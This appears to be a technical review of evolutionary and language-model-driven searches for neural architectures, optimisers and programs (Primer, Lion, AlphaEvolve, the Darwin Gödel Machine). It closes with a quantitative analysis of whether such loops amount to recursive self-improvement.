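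- It adds random noise to the input (0.16 points).

The summing of weights relies on Learn running during training but not during validation. Predict ends by loading the sum as the current weights, and Learn begins by restoring the previous ones. The sum therefore stays in place during validation. Researchers had long used a similar technique, averaging the weights, which gives the same classifications.

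### What people still supplied

AutoML-Zero starts from empty programs within a framework that the team designed. Each learning algorithm has a Setup, a Predict and a Learn function, it processes one example at a time, and only Learn can access the label. The team also chose the operations, the memory size, the tasks and the score. Because the programs have no loops, evolution would have to find every layer of a many-layered network separately.

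People also did much of the work after the search. Software removed lines that had no effect, and the team then deleted or reordered others by hand to understand the program. They also had to repair some evolved programs before using them on larger images. Some set their learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks but not on larger ones. Someone had to find that line and replace it with a tunable constant. These programs had overfit to the proxy task in a way that validation scores on similar tasks cannot reveal.

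### Starting from a program that works

Evolution can also start from an existing algorithm. Real and colleagues filled the population with their rediscovered neural network and varied the training conditions. When programs could make only 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training, a standard human technique. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. Noise inside the network, which helps prevent overfitting, evolved in 8 of 30 runs when programs had only 80 training examples and in none of 30 when they had 800.

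Starting from a human-designed model makes it possible to search over much larger models, where each evaluation takes hours and testing billions of failed candidates would take too long. The search also builds on years of human work. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) seeded its population with the transformer and searched directly on English-to-German translation. It introduced the hurdles that AutoML-Zero later used, which gave promising candidates more training than weak ones.

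*Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the search kept self-attention and added convolutions in a parallel path, and that the search space was designed around combinations of the two. The resulting network scored a record 29.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A smaller version matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and a version with 7 million weights outscored the transformer by 0.7 BLEU.

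The same search was at the centre of the dispute over carbon emissions. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports that it cost up to $150,000, using 200 TPU chips, and describes a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250. The cheaper search found a network that did slightly better than the evolved one in three of four comparisons.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason for caution in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tried many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that many brought no improvement. They also observed that most widely used models were still close to the original transformer.

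### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. Its programs consist of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, but the population starts as copies of the transformer written in those operations. This starting point was essential because 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, and small searches from random programs made no useful progress.

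Each candidate had a fixed amount of training time, so a change that slowed every step helped only if the model learned enough more per step to compensate. The goal was to find the best language model after 24 hours of training on one TPU. To save computation, the search trained candidates for at most 7 hours and stopped the weaker half at each hurdle, which cut the average to 1.1 hours. About 25,000 candidates therefore took roughly 1,150 TPU-days.

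Most of the gain came from two changes:

- The feed-forward part squares the output of its ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3, while negative inputs still give 0.
- The attention part applies a small convolution to its queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and combines), which mixes in information from the two preceding tokens.

The evolved program contained many other changes, including a multiplication by −1.12 that made no difference. Researchers tested the changes separately, found that some were generally harmful, and recommended a version called Primer-EZ with only the two changes described above.

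Primer needed 4.2 times less computation than T5, an earlier Google language model, to reach the same quality. In another comparison, So and colleagues tested Primer against a transformer with three recent improvements designed by people. The table shows how many TPU-hours each model, with about 537 million weights, needed to reach a given perplexity.

| Perplexity | Original T5 | Improved transformer | Primer |
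|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

At the quality of the original T5, the human improvements alone cut the computation by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by a further factor of 1.2. At the higher quality, Primer needed half as much computation as the improved transformer. These savings grow with the length of training because the weaker model's progress slows down, and the team warns that this makes it possible to inflate them.

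A later independent test found a smaller effect. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion weights on the same data with the same recipe, changing one thing at a time. Models with squared ReLU averaged 48.78% on 12 benchmarks, against 48.29% for the baseline, which uses the more elaborate SwiGLU activation. The difference is 2.36 times the standard deviation between baseline runs. However, they tested 19 modifications, and if none had any effect, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one differed from the baseline by this much. They trained the squared-ReLU version only once and did not test Primer's convolutions. Squared ReLU may well be slightly better than SwiGLU, but the evidence does not suggest a large gain.

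### Lion

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues used regularised evolution to search for a better rule, starting from AdamW and allowing 45 mathematical functions.

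In a first test, the best of 2 million random programs was still far worse than AdamW. Evolution that started from AdamW beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though the tuning used four times as much computation. The gain therefore came from new program structure as well as better settings.

Each run used 100 TPUs for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 89% were equivalent to earlier programs and needed no training, which reduced the computation roughly tenfold. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days, including repeated runs and further runs that started from the best program so far.

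Performance on small tasks was again a poor guide to performance on larger ones. In many runs, fitness on the search tasks kept rising while the same programs got worse on a task about 500 times larger. The programs were intended for tasks more than 10,000 times larger than the search tasks, so the team tested promising ones on tasks ten and then a hundred times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

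The program they selected included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step, none of which it needed. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. People reduced it to the following rule, called Lion:

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here g is the gradient, m its running average, w the weight, η the learning rate, and λ a setting that shrinks large weights. Apart from this shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of two, which saves memory.

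The simplification involved some judgement. The evolved program updated its average in two steps, with constants near 0.9 and 1.1, which combine into one:

$$-0.1\,g + 1.1\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,m) = 0.01\,g + 0.99\,m$$

With the program's exact constants, 0.899 and 1.109, the result is 0.997 instead of 0.99. The rounding shortened the average's memory from about 330 steps to about 100.

Optimisers based on the sign of the gradient already existed. Lion's use of two different averaging constants was the more important contribution, because versions with a single constant did worse than AdamW on ImageNet.

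Lion's gains depend strongly on the setting. A transformer for images reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW, but strong data augmentation reduced the lead to 0.65 points. On ResNet-50, the lead was 0.1 points. Lion trained one image generator in 2.3 times fewer steps. It trained language models up to twice as fast on a small collection of books, but on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens it gave the same perplexity as the standard optimiser throughout training. Chen and colleagues also expect no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. They ran all these comparisons themselves, although they tuned the competing optimisers too.

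Later evidence on sign-based updates is mixed. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, reports that the abrupt switch between plus and minus can prevent some models from converging, and describes a variant that replaces it with a smooth curve. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates. This is some evidence that the idea is sound, but the search also kept AdamW-style terms and trained its candidates for only 500 steps.

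### Use in 2025 and 2026

None of the three discoveries appears to have become a standard choice. For their conventional baseline language model in 2026, Zhao and colleagues chose a transformer with ordinary attention, SwiGLU and AdamW, and listed squared ReLU among the modifications to test. This one baseline shows that neither squared ReLU nor Lion is the usual starting point, but not how many developers use them. Lion has at least one documented commercial use, in Google's model for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

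## Language models as the source of mutations

Regularised evolution and AutoML-Zero change their candidates at random and rely on selection to keep the few changes that help. Since 2023, several systems have used a large language model to write the changes, while keeping the rest of the loop much the same. The model receives a parent program, its score and the results of earlier attempts, and returns an edited copy.

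### A model in place of a random edit

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIR*, write this step as

$$P_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{LLM}}\left(\,\cdot \mid \text{prompt}(P_t^{\text{par}}, H_t)\right)$$

Here P_t^par is the parent at step t, H_t is the feedback from earlier evaluations, and the prompt is the text that combines them. The language model gives every possible reply a probability, π_LLM, and the child P_{t+1} is drawn at random according to these probabilities. Regularised evolution also draws its child at random, but from a distribution that depends only on the parent.

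Every mutation in the NASNet space produces a network that can train, because the designers ruled out everything else, but a mutation to free-form code may produce a child that doesn't run. In Liu and colleagues' searches, about 5% to 20% of children failed to run, depending on the type of network. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more failures on a mix of programming tasks, where only 40% to 48% of edits gave a valid program. AutoML-Zero could tolerate many useless random edits because it tested thousands of programs per second, but a search that trains a real network for each child cannot.

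Edits by a language model can also be much larger than those in regularised evolution, which changes at most one of forty choices. An illustrative edit in the paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve increases the number of blocks in an image classifier from three to six, replaces the optimiser Adam with AdamW, and adds weight decay, all in one reply. If the child scores better, nobody can tell from the score which of the three changes was responsible.

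The third difference is that a language model tends to propose whatever was common in its training text, whereas a uniform mutation is as likely to insert an unpopular operation as a popular one. In the AlphaEvolve example, the reason given for the new optimiser is that AdamW is generally better than Adam, which is common advice and not a result of the search. This bias saves time when the common advice is right, but it also makes unusual designs less likely.

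### EvoPrompting

*EvoPrompting* (2023), by Chen, Dohan and So, applied this idea to neural architecture search. David So had earlier led the Evolved Transformer and Primer searches, which used random mutations. In EvoPrompting, each candidate is a piece of code that defines a network. An evaluation function trains the network and returns a fitness score, which can combine accuracy with other properties. The language model performs both mutation and crossover, so it can combine ideas from several parents. The search space is any code the model can produce, so nobody has to list the permitted operations.

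The best-known test was CLRS, a set of 30 tasks in which a network learns to carry out textbook algorithms such as sorting or finding shortest paths. In the per-task scores that Liu and colleagues reprint, the evolved networks averaged 80.9%, compared with 76.0% for Triplet-GMPNN, a hand-designed network of nearly the same size. The evolved networks were better on 23 tasks and worse on 7. Four tasks (heapsort, bubble sort, quicksort and depth-first search) improved by 20 to 39 points each and account for about two thirds of the total gain. On most of the others, the difference was small.

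### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to programs of many kinds. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as a successor to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, and list how the two differ:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
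| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators at once |
| Replies needed from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a larger model | No benefit | Better results |

To start a search, the user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be very crude, with functions that just return constants. Each cycle then works as follows:

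1. The system draws a parent and several other programs from its database.
2. It assembles a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores, and an instruction to improve the parent. The user can add equations or research papers. The system can also vary the wording at random, and the language model can propose new instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. The model replies with one or more edits. Each edit quotes an exact passage of the parent and gives the text to replace it with. For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole code instead.
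4. The system applies the edits, runs the child and scores it.
5. It stores promising children in the database together with their scores.

Novikov and colleagues used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many candidates and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

A search can score children in stages, so that only those that do well on easy tests go on to harder ones, much like the hurdles in AutoML-Zero. It can also use several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the one score they cared about, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples. Users can even have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but selection will then also favour any quirks the grader scores highly.

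Because the system needs only thousands of candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing on each. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take about 4,200 processor-days, about a third more than the 3,150 GPU-days of a regularised evolution run, although the processors differ.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such algorithms by gradient descent, and evolved it into one that found the new algorithm. This took 15 mutations, which changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function. One addition penalises numbers that are far from an integer or half-integer, because the scoring function rounds every number to the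 nearest of these to make sure the solution is exact. Altogether the search improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Others can check these results because each is a mathematical object whose properties a computer can verify.

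Google's reported savings are harder to check. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up an important kernel (a low-level routine) used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, which computes attention, by up to 32.5%, and improved job scheduling in Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

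The first two figures imply that the kernel was a small part of the training. If "23%" means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, it now takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time. Saving 19% of the kernel's time saved 1% of the total, so the kernel had taken up about 5% of the total, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. The change divides the same matrix multiplication into pieces more efficiently and leaves Gemini's architecture unchanged. One per cent of a very expensive training run is still a lot of money, and Google DeepMind says this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

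Other teams have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to further problems, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. With equal budgets, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but the results suggest that the method does not depend on Google's models.

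### Restricting what the model chooses

AlphaEvolve gives the language model a lot of freedom. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether architecture search works better when the model has less freedom. Their system represents a network as a tree, with the whole model at the top, its modules below, and settings such as the number of channels at the ends of the branches. A mutation of the tree can change a setting, swap one module for another, insert or delete a module, build a new module from existing ones, or repeat a type of change that worked before. The system draws on about 1,400 modules that a program extracted from four public code libraries.

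An ordinary program picks the type of change and then one of three kinds of instruction, telling the language model to rely on its own knowledge, go against it, or fill in only a few remaining details. The program also randomly picks the places and modules involved. The language model then completes the change so that the network runs.

The program uses Thompson sampling to pick the type of change. For each type, it counts how often the child beat its parent. After 3 successes in 5 attempts, for example, its estimate of the success rate is a Beta(4, 3) distribution, with an average of 4/7, or 57%. The program draws a random number from each type's distribution and uses the type with the highest number. For a type with no record, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that type still has a chance of being picked. Half the time, the program ignores the record and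 picks at random, because the most useful type of change may shift as the networks improve.

The main comparison used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every search started from the same small network, a version of MobileNetV3, and trained 100 architectures for one epoch each. The table shows the accuracy of the best network from each search.

| How the search produced each child | Accuracy |
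|---|---|
| No search (starting network) | 24.2% |
| Model rewrites the code | 28.6% |
| Model rewrites a configuration file | 28.9% |
| Model plans a tree transformation freely | 33.4% |
| The same, with a record of past results and ideas from research papers | 35.0% |
| Program sets the direction, and the model relies on its knowledge or goes against it | 34.0% |
| The same, plus instructions that leave the model few choices | 36.2% |
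| The same, plus repeats of successful changes | 38.9% |
| The same, plus Thompson sampling | 40.8% |

When the model rewrote the configuration file freely, progress soon stalled. Instructions that left it few choices slowed the search at first but produced better networks in the end. Yoshimura and colleagues attribute the stalling to the model's tendency to propose designs like those in its training data.

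These searches are noisy, and the table has no error bars. In one variation on the method, the program ignored its record in a fifth of cases instead of half, and accuracy fell from 40.8% to 34.7%, below the 38.9% it got by always ignoring the record. Chance explains this pattern more easily than the setting does, so differences of two or three points in the table may also be noise.

The central finding has better support. When the team removed the instructions that leave the model few choices and repeated the search with language models of three sizes, accuracy fell by 5.7, 4.0 and 5.5 points. The full method also still beat free code-writing when each network trained for 100 epochs, by 81.7% to 75.0%. The longer training matters because accuracy after one epoch is an unusual goal, and advice in a language model's training text may be wrong for it.

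The scoring method influenced the designs here too. One search started from a network with attention layers and trained each candidate for one epoch. The best network it found had no attention layers, because they train slowly.

People also supplied much of the useful knowledge in this system. The full method reached 33.2% with only the starting network's modules and basic PyTorch modules, 7.6 points lower than with the modules from all four libraries. Leaving fewer choices to the model therefore worked best when the program had many human-made modules to choose from.

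### Describing the architecture to the model

Another possible reason for poor edits is that code makes a network's structure hard to follow. If an edit changes the size of one layer's output, every layer that uses this output has to accept the new size, and those layers may be many lines away. GraphIR adds a summary of the network to the prompt. A program analyses the code, runs the network on example inputs, and lists:

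- the form of the inputs and outputs;
- the modules and operations;
- structural facts, such as where the network adds two results together;
- which operation passes its result to which.

The language model still edits the code itself. After each edit, the program produces a new summary for the child.

Liu and colleagues first checked whether the summary helps a model answer questions about a network, such as which operation produced a given result. The average score over six kinds of question rose from 0.41 with the code alone to 0.50 with the summary. The test was small. The two scores for finding the right operation match 7 and 4 correct answers out of 13, and those for predicting failures match 3 and 2 out of 12.

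They then added GraphIR to OpenEvolve and ran searches on MNIST1D-Shuffle, a small task that involves classifying one-dimensional signals. Each search started from a convolutional network with 54.7% accuracy and made 100 edits. Three of the rows below are for general methods of describing code, which the team adapted to networks.

| Description in the prompt | Runs | Accuracy | Weights in the network |
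|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain OpenEvolve) | 1 | 59.1% | 5,400 |
| CodeGRAG-style | 3 | 66.4% ± 3.6 | 15,300 |
| GraphCode-style | 3 | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 18,300 |
| CPG-style | 3 | 70.1% ± 3.5 | 21,500 |
| GraphIR | 10 | 71.6% ± 2.1 | 28,700 |

All four descriptions did much better than the code alone, but the code alone was tested in only one run. GraphIR's lead over the CPG-style description is smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy also rises with network size in every row, and the average GraphIR network is more than five times as large as the one from plain OpenEvolve. Some of the gain may therefore come from edits that made the network bigger.

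In a wider comparison across four types of network, GraphIR averages 69.1%, against 61.7% for OpenEvolve and 64.8% for EvoPrompting. However, GraphIR's convolutional figure comes from its best run, and its other three figures are also higher than the averages Liu and colleagues report elsewhere. Using those averages lowers GraphIR's overall result to 66.1% and its lead over EvoPrompting from 4.3 points to 1.4.

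The results on CLRS are stronger because network size cannot explain them. The search used only the depth-first search task, and the team then tested the resulting design on all 30 tasks. It averaged 89.2%, compared with 76.0% for the hand-designed starting network, which had almost exactly as many weights. The 26-point lead over plain OpenEvolve is less informative because OpenEvolve's final network averaged 62.7%, which is worse than the starting network.

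In a test with three runs per version, about 20 children failed per search with GraphIR's full summary, compared with 15 without the connections between operations and 17 without the facts about each operation. The full summary led to fewer errors from mismatched sizes, with 7 compared with 14 and 17, and the highest accuracy, at 73.5% compared with 71.5% and 67.1%. It seems to help the model make edits that are more useful, but not more likely to run.

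### Memory across runs

Most of these systems start every search from nothing, even after solving a similar problem. When a search ends in EvoMem, a language model describes the changes that helped, and the system stores the most promising as short notes on each idea and why it seemed to work. Before each mutation in later searches, the system looks for relevant notes and adds at most three to the prompt as advice. For example, a search for ways to pack circles into a region used a note about spreading out points, which came from an earlier geometry problem.

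Volkov and colleagues tested EvoMem on geometry, question answering, numerical code and GPU kernels, but not on architecture search. No search could use notes from earlier work on the same problem. With EvoMem's memory, final scores were 6.4% better on average, and searches needed 5.9 times fewer candidates on average to match the result without it.

The second average overstates the benefit. Individual results ranged from 22 times faster to 20 times slower, and averaging such ratios gives speedups more weight than equally large slowdowns. If one search is 4 times faster and another 4 times slower, the effects cancel, but the average of their speedups, 4 and 0.25, is about 2.1.

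A more careful experiment used a single problem, packing 32 circles, with five runs per version. The best known score is 2.937.

| Advice in the prompt | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.815 | 0.068 |
| Random notes from memory | 2.822 | 0.068 |
| Notes from a simpler search of the memory | 2.838 | 0.221 |
| Notes without a filter for related tasks | 2.871 | 0.115 |
| Generic advice | 2.881 | 0.053 |
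| Full EvoMem | 2.934 | 0.004 |

Full EvoMem was the best and by far the most consistent. A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.02 for its lead over no advice and about 0.09 for its lead over generic advice. Generic advice alone closed over half the gap to the best known score, so a well-written prompt may provide much of the benefit.

The notes also had surprisingly little direct effect on the code. In an automated check, children adopted only 4% of the ideas in their prompts, although this was far more than the 0.25% for random notes. A few good ideas could still matter a lot, because later programs inherit them. Writing the notes increased the number of tokens the language models processed by about 9%.

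### Archives instead of an age rule

None of these systems, as their developers describe them, removes programs because of their age. The table shows which programs can become parents.

| System | Possible parents |
|---|---|
| Regularised evolution | The 100 most recent networks |
| AlphaEvolve | An archive inspired by MAP-Elites and islands |
| CodeEvolve | Several islands |
| EvoMem's experiments | A MAP-Elites archive of up to 75 programs, on one island |
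| Yoshimura and colleagues | The best 5 networks in searches of 100, or the best 25 in searches of 500 |

MAP-Elites sorts programs into boxes by features such as length and keeps the best program in each box, so a short program that scores 80 can survive alongside a long one that scores 90. Islands are separate populations that evolve mostly on their own, so one successful program cannot quickly take over all of them. Both methods preserve variety, as aging does, but unlike aging they can keep a good program indefinitely. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only correct, highly ranked programs to its database, whereas regularised evolution adds every child to its population.

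Keeping the best-scoring candidates makes sense for many of AlphaEvolve's problems. If a lucky run finds a way to multiply matrices with 48 multiplications, the method is valid however it was found. Scores from training a neural network, however, depend partly on luck. In Yoshimura and colleagues' system, a network with a lucky score can remain a parent until better scores displace it. Its children will usually score lower, so the program may also record useful changes as failures. None of these studies tested an age rule, but the 2018 argument for one applies equally here.

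### Prior knowledge or selection

A language model could improve a search simply because its training data contained many good networks. That seems to be an advantage in a small search space. Yoshimura and colleagues list results on NAS-Bench-201, the table of 15,625 cells, for search methods including CoLLM-NAS and GENIUS, an earlier method that also uses a language model.

| Method | Networks tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
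|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 500 | 93.70% | 71.04% |
| Regularised evolution | 500 | 93.92% | 71.84% |
| GENIUS | 10 | 93.79% | 70.91% |
| CoLLM-NAS | 100 | 94.37% | 73.44% |
| Best cell in the table | – | 94.37% | 73.51% |

With 10 networks, GENIUS did about as well as random search with 500, and CoLLM-NAS came close to the best possible result with 100. These results are consistent with a good first guess followed by a short search. But NAS-Bench-201 has been public since 2020, so the models' training text may have included descriptions of its best cells. If it did, the results would be weak evidence of how well the models do on a new problem.

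In a larger search space, random choices did better than the language model's. Yoshimura and colleagues ran searches that could only swap modules, and varied whether the language model or chance chose the place and the replacement. Each search tried 100 networks, so training took about the same amount of compute. When the model chose the place and picked the replacement from eight random modules, the best network reached 30.0%. With a random place, it reached 34.3%, and with both choices random, 35.6%. The model still set the new module's details in every case, so the experiment didn't test a search without a model, and each search was run only once. Yoshimura and colleagues add that the model's knowledge is more useful when a search makes fewer swaps. Even so, the ordering fits the other results from their system, in which the model's preferences helped early on and then held the search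 back.

The two lines of research produced different results on whether stronger language models help. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with better models. In the tree-based system, models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights reached 41.3%, 40.8% and 40.0%, so the largest did slightly worse than the others. The results probably differ because AlphaEvolve's models have to write long, difficult programs, while the tree-based system leaves its model only small decisions that a weak model can make.

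To measure what selection adds, a team could give the model the original program every time, rather than an improved one, and keep the best of its replies. If this method and the full loop generated the same number of candidates, any advantage of the full loop would come from building on earlier successes. The experiments on GraphIR, EvoMem and the tree-based system use selection in every version, so they compare ways of proposing changes but do not measure what selection adds.

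The matrix-multiplication search suggests that selection matters, because its final program was 15 mutations away from the start. If each step had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a reply, a loop that keeps every success would need about 300 replies, while getting all 15 steps in a single reply would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Real steps are not independent, and a strong model can make several good changes at once, which narrows the gap. If the model can solve a problem in one or two edits, repeated sampling could work just as well as evolution.

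## Whether these loops improve themselves

The searches described so far produced better networks and programs, but very few produced anything that made the next search better. Their relevance to AI systems that improve AI systems depends on this distinction.

### Fixed proposers, learning proposers and recursive ones

In regularised evolution, the candidates improve, but the procedure that proposes them stays fixed. The last mutation follows the same rules as the first, so later children are better only because their parents are better. AutoML-Zero also works this way, even though its candidates are learning algorithms, because nothing a program learns can affect the random edits.

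The controller in Zoph and Le's search learned to propose much better networks over the course of the run. Those networks did none of the designing, since an image classifier can't propose an architecture. The rule that trained the controller (REINFORCE) never changed, and what the controller learned applied to only one search space.

Recursive self-improvement also requires the output of one run to become the improver in the next run, or at least speed it up. EvoMem does this in a small way, because notes from finished searches help later ones, although the language model that writes the notes stays the same. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a better example, since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits. But a model that trains 1% faster is no better at writing edits unless someone spends the saved computation on improving it.

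The idea of searching for programs that improve themselves is much older than architecture search. In their paper on AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Lenat and a 1987 thesis by Schmidhuber as early proposals. They say their own goals are similar, but that they have "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers found that some writers apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve the model itself. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development without any human involvement. AlphaEvolve already meets the broadest definition, so the label is not very informative, and researchers need to measure how strong the feedback is.

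### How much feedback adds

Suppose that one round of work improves a system by g, and that this gain makes possible a further gain r times as large. The second gain is then rg, the third is r²g, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the total improvement when the first gain is 10%.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
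|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 200% | none |
| 1.1 | 61% | 159% | 573% | none |

Feedback adds about one point to the original ten at r = 0.1, but makes the total ten times as large as the first gain at r = 0.9. The limit is very sensitive to r near the threshold, where raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 200%. It is also hard to tell early which side of the threshold a loop is on, because loops with r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are only 20 points apart after five rounds.

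The calculation makes four assumptions:

- r stays the same from round to round;
- gains add up as percentages of the starting level (if they multiply instead, r = 0.9 gives a total of about 165%, which is larger but still finite);
- nobody adds hardware, staff or outside ideas between rounds;
- the measured gains are real, and they are gains in the ability to make further improvements.

None of these holds exactly in practice. Evaluation time lowers r, because a faster proposer speeds up only part of the loop. Suppose writing code takes 20% of a research cycle and running experiments takes 80%. If an AI system halves the time for writing code, the cycle takes 90% as long as before. Even if it wrote code instantly, the cycle would take 80% as long. In regularised evolution, training takes nearly all the time, so a faster proposer would barely shorten the loop. A proposer with better ideas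 could still help by needing fewer candidates.

Diminishing returns lower r over time, as the easy improvements run out. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round. The first three gains are 10%, 12% and 13.2%, which looks like the start of an explosion. The gains then level off and shrink, and the total gain approaches about 84%.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops a fuller model with a similar threshold. Its central quantity is

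$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is how strongly a gain in research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If *a* is twice σ, for example, a laboratory that carries 60% of the potential effect through to its next model is above the threshold, at 1.2, while one that carries through 40% is below it, at 0.8.

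In the basic version of the model, more computing power or more researchers make progress faster but leave the number unchanged. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of self-amplification, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the effect of an extra gain can grow. With a value of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 20% every six months, however much computing power the laboratory has.

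Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a value of 0.6 for their own improvements and 0.5 for improvements they pick up from the other, the combined value is 1.1. Burtsev offers these scenarios as illustrations and makes no forecast.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the loop's output does become its improver. Each candidate is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The agents edit their own software. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin version relies on tests.

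A run starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent failing a task and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it works. The best children in the main experiment go on to a total of 200.
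5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

To choose parents, the program gives each agent a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves only 20% still has a weight of 0.05. Weak agents therefore become parents far more often than in regularised evolution. Nothing leaves the archive because of its age.

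The agents rewrote their tools and their way of working. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Later ones could view selected lines, replace a single passage, or make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. The language model that powered the agents never changed, nor did o1 and its instructions, the rule for choosing parents, or the tests. Zhang and colleagues would eventually like agents to retrain their own models but left this out because of the computation it requires.

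They ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot has programming tasks in several languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent always edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
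| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement, because there the candidates improve but the editor does not. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement needed no recursion. As a very rough estimate, if the gain with a fixed editor is g and the full system's gain is g/(1−r), where r is the strength of the feedback, then r is about 0.37 on SWE-bench and 0.42 on Polyglot. A score that can't exceed 100% isn't an ideal scale for this, and 80 rounds may be too few for the gain to reach its limit, but the feedback appears to have been real and well below 1.

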